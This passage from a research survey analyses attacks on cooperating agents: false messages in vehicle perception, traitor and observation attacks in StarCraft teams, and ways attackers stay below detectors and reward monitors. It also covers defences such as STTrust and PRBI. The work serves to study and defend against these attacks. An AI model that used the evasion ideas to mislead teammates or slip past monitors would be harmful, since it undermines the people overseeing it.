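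GLST gave much weaker protection when Lin and colleagues tested it with other fusion rules and a single attacker. With V2VNet, it raised AP at 0.7 overlap under the white-box Pretend Benign attack from 42 to 49, whereas perfectly removing the attacker would give 80. With F-Cooper, it lowered AP from 40 to 31. GLST may work better with Where2comm because it adjusts attention weights.

Two features of the design could also limit it. One bad score only partly reduces a sender's influence, since a sender with scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 still has a total of 0.69. GLST selects locations where the receiver is unsure but the receiver's own features respond strongly, so it will usually not select a place hidden behind a van, which gives little response.

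### Checking whether a partner's story holds together over time

A receiver that cannot check a report against its own view can still check it against the sender's earlier reports. Real cars do not appear from nowhere, jump sideways or vanish. STTrust, the defence that Lin and colleagues propose, uses this in three steps:

1. It compares the partner's map with the receiver's own where both show objects, and rejects the message if they clearly disagree.
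2. It shifts the areas where the partner showed objects in the previous frame to allow for movement, and measures their overlap with the current ones. An overlap of at least 0.45 is good, 0.30 or less is a strong anomaly, and anything in between is a mild one.
3. It counts one point for a mild anomaly and two for a strong one over the last 11 results. Two points suspend the partner until it has produced four good frames in a row, and 20 points exclude it for good.

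A new partner needs five good frames in a row before the receiver uses its messages. The table shows how much each step contributes on OPV2V with V2VNet fusion. "Caught" is the share of attacked messages that the receiver rejected, and "false alarms" is the share of honest messages it rejected.

| Check | White-box Pretend Benign: caught / false alarms | Fast zero-query: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
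| Step 1 only | almost 0% / almost 0% | almost 0% / almost 0% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 80.3% / 4.1% | 38.5% / 6.0% |
| All three steps | 99.9% / 30.3% | 95.1% / 30.2% |

The history lets STTrust catch nearly every attack but also causes most of the false alarms. STTrust suspends an honest partner for at least four frames after one strong anomaly. If one partner in a hundred is malicious, about 97% of the messages STTrust rejects come from honest senders.

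In these tests, the false alarms reduced detection accuracy only slightly. Under white-box Pretend Benign, AP at 0.7 overlap was 77 with STTrust, compared with the ideal 80. When the attacker lied in only some frames, STTrust still rejected it almost every time. Making the white-box perturbations smoother over time lowered the rejection rate only from 99.4% to 98.5%. Lin and colleagues do not claim that this result holds for every attacker that tries to keep its messages consistent.

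Poor positioning is a more serious problem. With random position errors of 0.2 metres, STTrust accepted only 4.4% of honest messages, and with errors of 0.5 metres it accepted none. A heading error of half a degree had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues consider the rejections reasonable because badly aligned messages no longer improved detection. Their tests support this for AP, but STTrust would mostly switch off cooperation in a fleet with errors of this size. It could also permanently exclude an honest vehicle with poor positioning, because it counts repeated disagreement as strong evidence against a vehicle. Packet loss of 30% reduced acceptance of honest messages to 34%.

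On V2V4Real, STTrust achieved the ideal score against all three versions of Pretend Benign. This is weak evidence that it can distinguish attackers from honest partners, because the dataset has only two vehicles. The receiver's only partner is the attacker, so a defence that refused every message would have scored equally well. Refusing every message even gave a slightly higher AP than honest cooperation (55 compared with 53 at 0.5 overlap).

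### When the receiver's own data may be false

The checks so far trust the receiver's own view. *All Vehicles Can Lie* drops this assumption, because an attacker could shine false laser returns into the receiver's scanner or intercept its data. Its method, PRBI, uses the receiver's last trusted detections as the reference. If $D^t$ is the set of boxes detected in frame $t$ and $M$ the number that match a box in the previous frame, the similarity is

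$$J = \frac{M}{|D^t| + |D^{t-1}| - M}$$

It averaged about 0.8 in honest scenes and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

When the similarity drops below a threshold, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups, runs the detector on each, and records which groups' results match the reference. The share of groups that match indicates how many vehicles are malicious. With five vehicles, a random group contains no malicious ones with probability 15/31 (about a half) if one vehicle is malicious and 7/31 (about a quarter) if two are. Each additional malicious vehicle roughly halves this probability, so if a share $\eta$ of the checks succeeds, the estimated number of malicious vehicles is $\log_2(1/\eta)$.

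PRBI then puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other. If the estimate is too low, a malicious vehicle stays in the second group and the group fails, which lowers $\eta$ and raises the estimate. If the estimate is high enough and the right vehicles are under suspicion, the second group passes and the estimate gradually falls. Over many frames, the estimate should settle near the true number of malicious vehicles, and a vehicle that has never belonged to a passing group is probably malicious.

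The method needs an average of 2.5 checks per frame, however many vehicles take part, and it restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its pre-attack level. The attackers knew the shared model and aimed to change as many detections as possible. The method looks practical against a fixed group of such attackers.

However, it requires the first frame to be correct, and a vehicle that lies only occasionally could build up a record of honest frames. A small lie might also go undetected. Suppose both frames contain 20 boxes and 18 match, which gives a similarity of 0.82. If an attacker hides one of the matched objects, 17 match and the similarity falls to 0.77. A threshold that separates 0.8 from 0.3 would not flag this, even if the missing object is the pedestrian behind the van.

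### From missed objects to crashes

The studies above score detections in recorded scenes. OPV2V, according to He and colleagues, consists of 70 scenarios from the CARLA driving simulator with 11,464 laser frames. The vehicles' paths are already fixed in such data, so a missed car cannot cause the receiver to crash. In a closed-loop test, the detections would control the vehicle, and its movement would change what its sensors record next.

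The danger of a missed object depends partly on its distance. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres per second and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. In simulation, the generator that Wang and colleagues trained erased 79% of the objects within 20 metres of a HEAL receiver. With a CodeFilling receiver, it erased 6% of the objects within 20 metres and 37% of those beyond 40 metres. A CodeFilling receiver would therefore detect many of the missed objects as the car got closer, often with time to brake.

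The danger also depends on how long an object stays hidden. If the attack erased each nearby object in 79% of frames, independently in each frame, it would hide a given object for a full second only about 9% of the time, and software that tracks objects between frames could fill most of the gaps. If the attack instead erased the same objects in every frame, 79% of nearby objects would stay hidden for the whole second. The removal rate is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how dangerous an attack is.

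False objects could cause a different kind of accident, for example by making a car brake suddenly in front of another. Against UniTrans in simulation, the generator raised false detections from 5 to 55 per frame, which a driving system might recognise as a fault. Against HEAL, it erased objects and also reduced false detections from 4.1 to 2.5, so the detections would look cleaner than usual.

The evidence is weakest for pedestrians. On V2X-Real, with a roadside laser scanner as the partner, HEAL's average precision (AP) for pedestrians was only 8.6 before the attack and 1.8 after it. A system with an AP of 8.6 could fail to brake for a pedestrian even without an attack, so a closed-loop test would need to run every scene with and without the false messages and compare the number of collisions.

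## Damage through messages compared with damage through actions

An attacker who controls a vehicle could send false features to the car behind it, but could also brake hard in front of that car. Any corrupted team member can similarly mislead its teammates or misbehave itself. Judging how serious message attacks are therefore requires comparing the damage the messages do on their own with the damage the same agent could do by acting badly.

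### Two routes to a lower reward

A harmful action changes the environment regardless of what the teammates believe. A robot that parks in a doorway blocks everyone, and the team also loses the work the robot would have done. An agent that sends a harmful message keeps doing its own job, and the team loses reward only if a receiver acts on the message.

Four returns on the same task help to separate these effects:

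- $R_{\text{clean}}$: nobody attacks.
- $R_{\text{none}}$: the agents have no channel and have learned to manage without one.
- $R_{\text{msg}}$: one agent sends harmful messages but keeps its trained action policy.
- $R_{\text{act}}$: the same agent takes harmful actions but keeps its trained message policy.

The difference $R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{none}}$ is the value of communication. It roughly limits the damage that messages can do to agents able to ignore them. If the honest agents act only on their own observations, nothing that a malicious sender transmits can change their actions, and the team earns about $R_{\text{none}}$. The honest agents' best joint policy $\pi$ must do at least as well in its own worst case:

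$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\text{messages}}\; R(\pi, \text{messages}) \;\gtrsim\; R_{\text{none}}$$

The limit is approximate for two reasons. Receivers that use messages until they notice an attack lose some extra reward in the meantime. Also, agents that trained with a channel may never have learned to perform well without it, so switching it off could leave them with much less reward than a team that trained without one.

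The damage has no such limit when a receiver trusts its messages, because a false message can override the receiver's own observations. Sun and colleagues found that undefended agents under attack sometimes did worse than agents that never communicate. One gradient attack in Traffic Junction raised collisions more than a hundredfold. In principle, messages can do more harm than actions, because an attacker whose broadcast could dictate what every receiver does would control $N-1$ agents instead of one.

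### An example with invented returns

In an invented example, a team earns a reward of 40 when nobody attacks, 30 without communication, 24 under a message-only attack and 10 under an action attack.

The message attack lowers the agents' reward by 16 points. Having no channel would lower it by 10, so the agents earn 6 points less by listening than they would by ignoring all messages. If they noticed the attack halfway through the episode and ignored all messages from then on, they would earn about 27 points, assuming that reward accrues evenly and that early mistakes have no later consequences.

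Receivers that can identify the malicious sender need to ignore only that agent. If the team earns 37 when that agent is silent, ignoring it would limit the damage to about 3 points. The value of the whole channel is therefore a loose limit on the damage in a large team, where most messages are honest.

The action attack lowers the team's score by 30 points, from 40 to 10, through two kinds of harm. If the team would score 22 with the corrupted agent idle and out of the way, then 18 of the 30 points are lost because the agent stops contributing and 12 because of what it actively does. A study that compares message attacks with action attacks also needs to measure the score with the agent idle, because an agent that sends false messages still does its own work.

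Percentages are a poor way to compare the two attacks. The losses here are 40% and 75%, but if the designers had given every episode a bonus of 100 points, the same behaviour would produce losses of 11% and 21%. The ratio of the two losses does not have this problem:

$$D = \frac{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{msg}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{act}}} = \frac{16}{30} \approx 0.53$$

Adding a constant to every return or multiplying all of them by a positive number does not change $D$. $D$ also works in tasks such as Traffic Junction, where returns are negative.

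Team size should affect $D$. In a simple model, each of $N$ agents independently contributes the same amount to the team's return. An idle agent lowers that return by a fraction $1/N$. A broadcast that makes every receiver lose a fraction $f$ of its contribution lowers it by $(N-1)f/N$, which is more whenever $f > 1/(N-1)$. That threshold is 25% in a team of five and about 5% in a team of twenty. The model leaves out honest messages, which dilute the attack and make a given $f$ harder to achieve in a large team, and active sabotage, which can reduce the return by far more than one agent's share.

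In Blumenkamp and Prorok's path-planning task, nearly all the harm to the 15 cooperative agents disappeared when the selfish agent's messages were turned off. However, the selfish agent moved to benefit itself, and an agent trying to block the warehouse might have done much more damage through its movements.

### What one corrupted unit can do in StarCraft

No published experiment appears to report the damage from both message attacks and action attacks on the same communicating team. The action attacks below all target teams without a learned message channel, so their results give only a rough idea of the scale of the damage.

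In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) took over one Stalker in a StarCraft team of two Stalkers and three Zealots, which faced the same mix of units controlled by the game. The team had trained with QMIX, a method that gives each agent its own Q-values and learns to combine them into an estimate for the team. The attacker learned by trial and error which actions most reduced the team's reward, while the other four units kept their trained policies. In 500 games per condition, the team's reward fell from 20.00 to 9.35 and its win rate fell from 99.8% to zero.

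Acting at random was enough to cause most of this damage. When the Stalker did so, the team won 3.4% of games and its reward was 11.10, which accounts for 8.90 of the 10.65 points lost, or about 84%. Always choosing the action with the lowest Q-value did only slightly more harm, with a reward of 10.52.

The Stalker's behaviour suggests that the attack hurt the team mainly by removing the Stalker's contribution. Under the trained attack, it left its teammates at once, hid until the enemy had nearly defeated them, and then moved forward to die as well. Lin and colleagues saw it sometimes lure some teammates away, but they did not test an idle Stalker, so it is uncertain how much of the damage came from its absence and how much from active harm.

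An experiment with Marines makes absence a less convincing explanation. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained teams of eleven Marines to fight eleven others, then turned one into a traitor rewarded for its own side's losses. The traitor had access only to its own observations. Without an attack, the teams won all 32 test games. With the traitor, a QMIX team won two of 32, and a team trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, won none.

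Guo and colleagues point out that ten trained Marines can beat eleven almost every time on a similar standard map. If ten are enough, losing one Marine's firepower does not explain the defeats. The traitor hid behind the others while they attacked, and Guo and colleagues think its behaviour affected its teammates' decisions. Units in this benchmark can see nearby allies, so those near the traitor observe its position and movement. If Guo and colleagues are right, much of the damage worked as a false message does, by leading honest agents into bad choices.

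The comparison is suggestive but incomplete because the ten honest Marines had always fought beside an eleventh, whereas Marines trained as a team of ten have learned tactics for that number. Removing the traitor from the map, or leaving it idle in a corner, would show whether the honest Marines failed because it misled them or because they could not adapt to fighting as a team of ten.

### Misleading teammates through behaviour

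*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that relies on this influence, called adversarial minority influence (AMI). It is designed for teams whether or not they communicate. The attacker controls one agent but does not know its teammates' networks. While training in a simulator, the attacker can see the full state and the reward, but once deployed it sees only its own observations.

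AMI rewards the corrupted agent for changing what its teammates do next. A natural measure of influence is the mutual information between the attacker's action $a^{\alpha}$ and the next action $a_i$ of teammate $i$, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With $s$ for the state and $\mathbf{a}$ for the honest agents' current actions, it is

$$I(a^{\alpha}; a_i \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = H(a_i \mid s, \mathbf{a}) - H(a_i \mid s, a^{\alpha}, \mathbf{a})$$

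where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. An attacker can score well on this measure without doing any harm. A robot that turns left whenever its teammate is about to turn left makes the teammate's next move easy to predict, but has not changed it. This kind of conformity lowers the last term, so Li and colleagues remove that term and keep the part that reflects influence on the victims.

An attacker can change teammates' actions without hurting the team, which is also why a successful message attack may have no impact. AMI therefore trains another reinforcement-learning agent to choose, at every step, a target action for each victim that would harm the team in the long run. The corrupted agent learns to push its teammates towards those actions. Li and colleagues report success in StarCraft, simulated robot control and a swarm of real robots.

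*CuDA2* (2024) brings traitors into a cooperative team, where they pursue the opposite goal. If the traitors join without replacing anyone, every original member still does its job, so the damage must come from interference alone. This makes them a useful comparison for message attacks, which also leave the sender doing its job.

### Attacks on what an agent sees

An observation attack alters an agent's sensor readings rather than its messages or actions, and the agent's own trained policy then picks a bad action. The threat is realistic where sensors are easier to reach than software.

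Lin and colleagues used it on the same Stalker. They first trained the harmful policy described above, then used the victim's network to compute changes to the Stalker's observation that would make it choose the same actions. The attack lowered the team's score by 10.62 points, almost exactly as much as direct control did. The changes totaled 8.3 on average, spread over 96 inputs that range from −1 to 1. For a poorly protected network, control of its inputs can therefore be nearly as damaging as control of its actions.

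This result is also relevant to messages, which Sun and colleagues describe as a subset of a policy's inputs. An attacker who can alter all of a victim's inputs can do at least as much harm as one who can alter only its messages to the same extent. How much harm messages alone can do depends on how strongly the victim's choice relies on them. A sender can make up for weaker control over each victim by reaching many at once, whereas Lin and colleagues attacked only one agent's observations.

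Guo and colleagues also tested observation attacks on the teams they had tested with a traitor. These attacks used a single gradient step to change each input by at most 0.05, apparently for every agent. The traitor did clearly more harm in three of the four cases. With QMIX and eleven Marines, the two attacks led to similar rewards, 9.76 and 9.88. MAPPO teams resisted the altered observations much better and still won 21 of 32 games in the five-unit task, but they lost every game with a traitor. A team's robustness to false inputs therefore poorly predicts its robustness to a traitor.

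### How large the losses are

The table compares the action attacks with two message attacks described earlier. Loss is the drop in return as a share of the clean return. Where a cell has two values, they are for QMIX and MAPPO.

| Route | Experiment | Attacker's knowledge | Budget | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Xue and colleagues: CommNet, Predator-Prey, one sender of three | Black-box | Any change, with a weak penalty for distance | 40% |
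| Messages | Standen and colleagues: shared observations, diagonal Predator-Prey | White-box | Distance of up to 1, in about half of the steps | 33% |
| Actions | Lin and colleagues: StarCraft, one unit of five | Black-box | Any action at every step | 53% |
| Actions | Guo and colleagues: StarCraft, one unit of five | Black-box | Any action at every step | 49% / 42% |
| Actions | Guo and colleagues: StarCraft, one Marine of eleven | Black-box | Any action at every step | 51% / 47% |
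| Observations | Lin and colleagues: StarCraft, one unit of five | White-box | Average total change of 8.3 over 96 inputs | 53% |
| Observations | Guo and colleagues: StarCraft, five units | White-box | 0.05 per input | 40% / 10% |
| Observations | Guo and colleagues: StarCraft, eleven Marines | White-box | 0.05 per input | 51% / 27% |

Action attacks reduce reward more in the table, but this does not show that they are more dangerous than message attacks. The action attacks were on StarCraft and the message attacks on Predator-Prey, and the two tasks score failure differently. StarCraft teams earn reward for damaging enemies even when they lose, so a team that loses about half its reward has lost practically every battle. In Predator-Prey, a team that catches nothing earns zero or less, so a team that loses 40% of its reward still catches prey more than half as often as before.

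The experimenters also gave the action attackers much more freedom than the message attackers. The action attackers could take any action available to their unit at every step, with no penalty for unusual behavior. Standen and colleagues limited the size and frequency of message changes, and Xue and colleagues stopped training their attacker at a preset threshold.

The rows also don't show how much communication helped the teams, because the action-attack teams had no message channel to switch off and neither message row includes a value for $R_{\text{none}}$.

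### Are false messages harder to notice?

Even if messages do less damage, an attacker may prefer them because they draw less attention. Sun and colleagues argue that an agent forced to act badly can be detected because it earns less reward, while one that only sends false messages keeps behaving normally. They add that people can recognise an abnormal action more easily than a false message, which can have the same form as an honest one. Xue and colleagues keep the malicious sender's original policies for the same reason.

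One strong point of the argument is that watching behaviour would point to the wrong agent. A message attack has to change somebody's actions to do damage, so the team does behave abnormally, but the odd actions come from the victims. If a false report sends a predator away from its prey, an observer looking for strange movements will suspect the predator. Excluding it would remove an honest agent and leave the malicious sender in the team.

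The point about reward is weaker, because a team often has only one shared reward, which rises or falls equally for every agent. In *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026), a study of traffic lights, a detector that flagged the agents with the lowest reward performed exactly at chance in every attack condition, probably because all the lights received the same reward.

An attack can make agents behave dangerously without lowering reward enough to alert anyone who monitors it. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) presents an observation attack on teams that have to respect safety limits as well as earn reward. The attack looks for changes to the agents' observations that raise the safety cost, a separate score for dangerous behaviour, while keeping the loss of reward within a tolerance. It picks harmful target actions for the compromised agents,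 assuming that the honest ones will respond in the way that best limits the danger. In the paper's experiments, the attack raised safety costs far more than earlier attacks did and preserved task reward.

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the added safety cost. This limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but only in proportion to the size of the perturbation, so going from one compromised agent to three raises it ninefold, while tripling the perturbation raises it threefold. The actual damage may grow more slowly than the limit. Their work also shows that the four returns are an incomplete measure of damage, since two attacks with the same $R$ could cause very different numbers of collisions.

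### Detecting altered messages

The main reply to the stealth argument is that a defender can examine every message. Behaving normally does not hide a sender whose messages look unusual. The filter that Xue and colleagues trained and the consistency checks in cooperative perception both caught false messages by examining them.

How well a statistical detector works depends on what it compares. Suppose a scout reports "north" or "south" according to where it sees prey, and it sees prey equally often in each direction. If an attacker swaps the two words, every report is false, but the receiver still gets each word half the time. A detector that checks only how often each message occurs cannot detect the swap. It would have to compare the reports with something else, such as what another agent saw or where the prey later turned up.

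The general limit is simple. If $P$ is the distribution of honest evidence available to the detector and $Q$ the distribution under attack, then

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}) - \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no attack}) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. For single words in the scout example it is zero. Once the detector also knows where the prey was, it is one, because every report contradicts the location. The same limit holds for actions, so harmful behaviour that stays close to what an honest agent might do is also hard to detect.

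Murimi came closest to a direct comparison by corrupting both observations and actions in the same communicating team. Each agent runs the traffic light at one intersection in a simulated city grid and uses a learned policy to decide which neighbours to listen to. The attacks inverted an agent's queue readings, added noise to them, fixed its light on one phase, or made several lights aim for the same phase. Murimi scored how well detectors ranked the agents by suspicion but did not compare the damage.

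The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted agent looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Both detectors in the table use each agent's pattern of behaviour and a signal from the network that chooses its communication links. V1 averages two separate scores, while V2 feeds all the features into one anomaly detector. Each figure is an average over attacks on 10%, 20% and 30% of the agents.

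| Attack | 25 agents, V1 | 25 agents, V2 | 100 agents, V1 | 100 agents, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted observations | 0.752 | 0.636 | 0.388 | 0.571 |
| Noisy observations | 0.530 | 0.488 | 0.411 | 0.541 |
| Fixed action | 0.364 | 0.592 | 0.742 | 0.905 |
| Coordinated actions | 0.392 | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.889 |

With 100 agents, bad actions were much easier to detect than bad observations, as expected from Sun and colleagues' argument. With 25 agents, both detectors were best at finding inverted observations, and V1 rated agents with fixed actions as less suspicious than honest ones. Whether bad actions are easier to detect than bad observations therefore depends on the team size and the detector.

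Corrupted observations also affect an agent's own actions, so none of these attacks changes messages alone. The action attacks were also crude, since a traffic light stuck on one phase is very easy to notice. A light that learned to cause congestion while still changing phases might have been far harder to find.

A detector that ranks agents well can still flag many honest ones. In the 100-agent grid with ten lights fixed on one phase, V2 had an AUC of 0.982. Murimi found that when it flagged ten agents, on average about 7.6 were corrupted, so two or three were honest. Cutting communication with flagged agents did not reliably help the team, and in one noise condition it did significant harm.

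### A fair test

A direct comparison should use one communicating team on a task where messages clearly improve performance. The experimenters would corrupt the same agent's messages in one attack and its actions in the other, then repeat the test with each of the other agents, because a scout may do harm mainly by sending false reports, while a fighter may do so mainly by failing to fight.

To compare damage through messages with damage through actions, one attacker should output altered messages and the other should output actions. Both should learn to minimize the team's reward, using the same algorithm and the same number of training episodes. They should also have the same information, for example only what the corrupted agent observes and receives.

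An attack on an agent's actions can also harm its teammates through the communication channel. If the corrupted agent walks into a corner, its trained message policy will accurately report the corner, and its teammates lose the information it would have gathered elsewhere. Repeating the action attack with the corrupted agent silent would show how much its reports still help or harm the others.

Matching the budgets is harder. There is no natural exchange rate between moving a message by 0.1 and taking a different action in one step out of ten. A shared detection rate avoids the problem. The experimenters would give one detector a record of all messages and actions, set it to raise a false alarm in, say, 1% of honest episodes, and train each attacker to maximise

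$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda \Pr(\text{alarm})$$

An experimenter would raise the penalty $\lambda$ until the detector catches both attackers equally often, for example in 20% of attacked episodes. The experimenter would then have to retrain the detector on the new attacks and the attackers against the retrained detector, because a detector trained only on conspicuous attacks would make both kinds of attack look stealthier than they are.

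Comparing the two attacks at the same detection rate could reverse the result. In the invented example, the action attack reduced performance by 30 points and the message attack by 16, which gives $D = 0.53$. If avoiding detection cut these losses to 8 and 12, $D$ would rise to 1.5 and the message attack would be more damaging. Reporting $D$ at several detection rates would show whether and where the order changes.

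Besides the clean team and the team without a channel, the test needs an agent that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that sends random legal messages. The idle agent separates the damage done by sabotage from the damage of losing a teammate's help, and the two random agents show how much the attacker's training adds. Running every condition both with trusting receivers and with a defence such as AME would show how close real receivers come to the limit set by the value of communication.

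The last condition should let the attacker use messages and actions together. An agent that reports a clear path and then blocks it could cause a larger loss than the sum of the losses from messages alone and actions alone, because the message leads the victims onto the path that the agent blocks.
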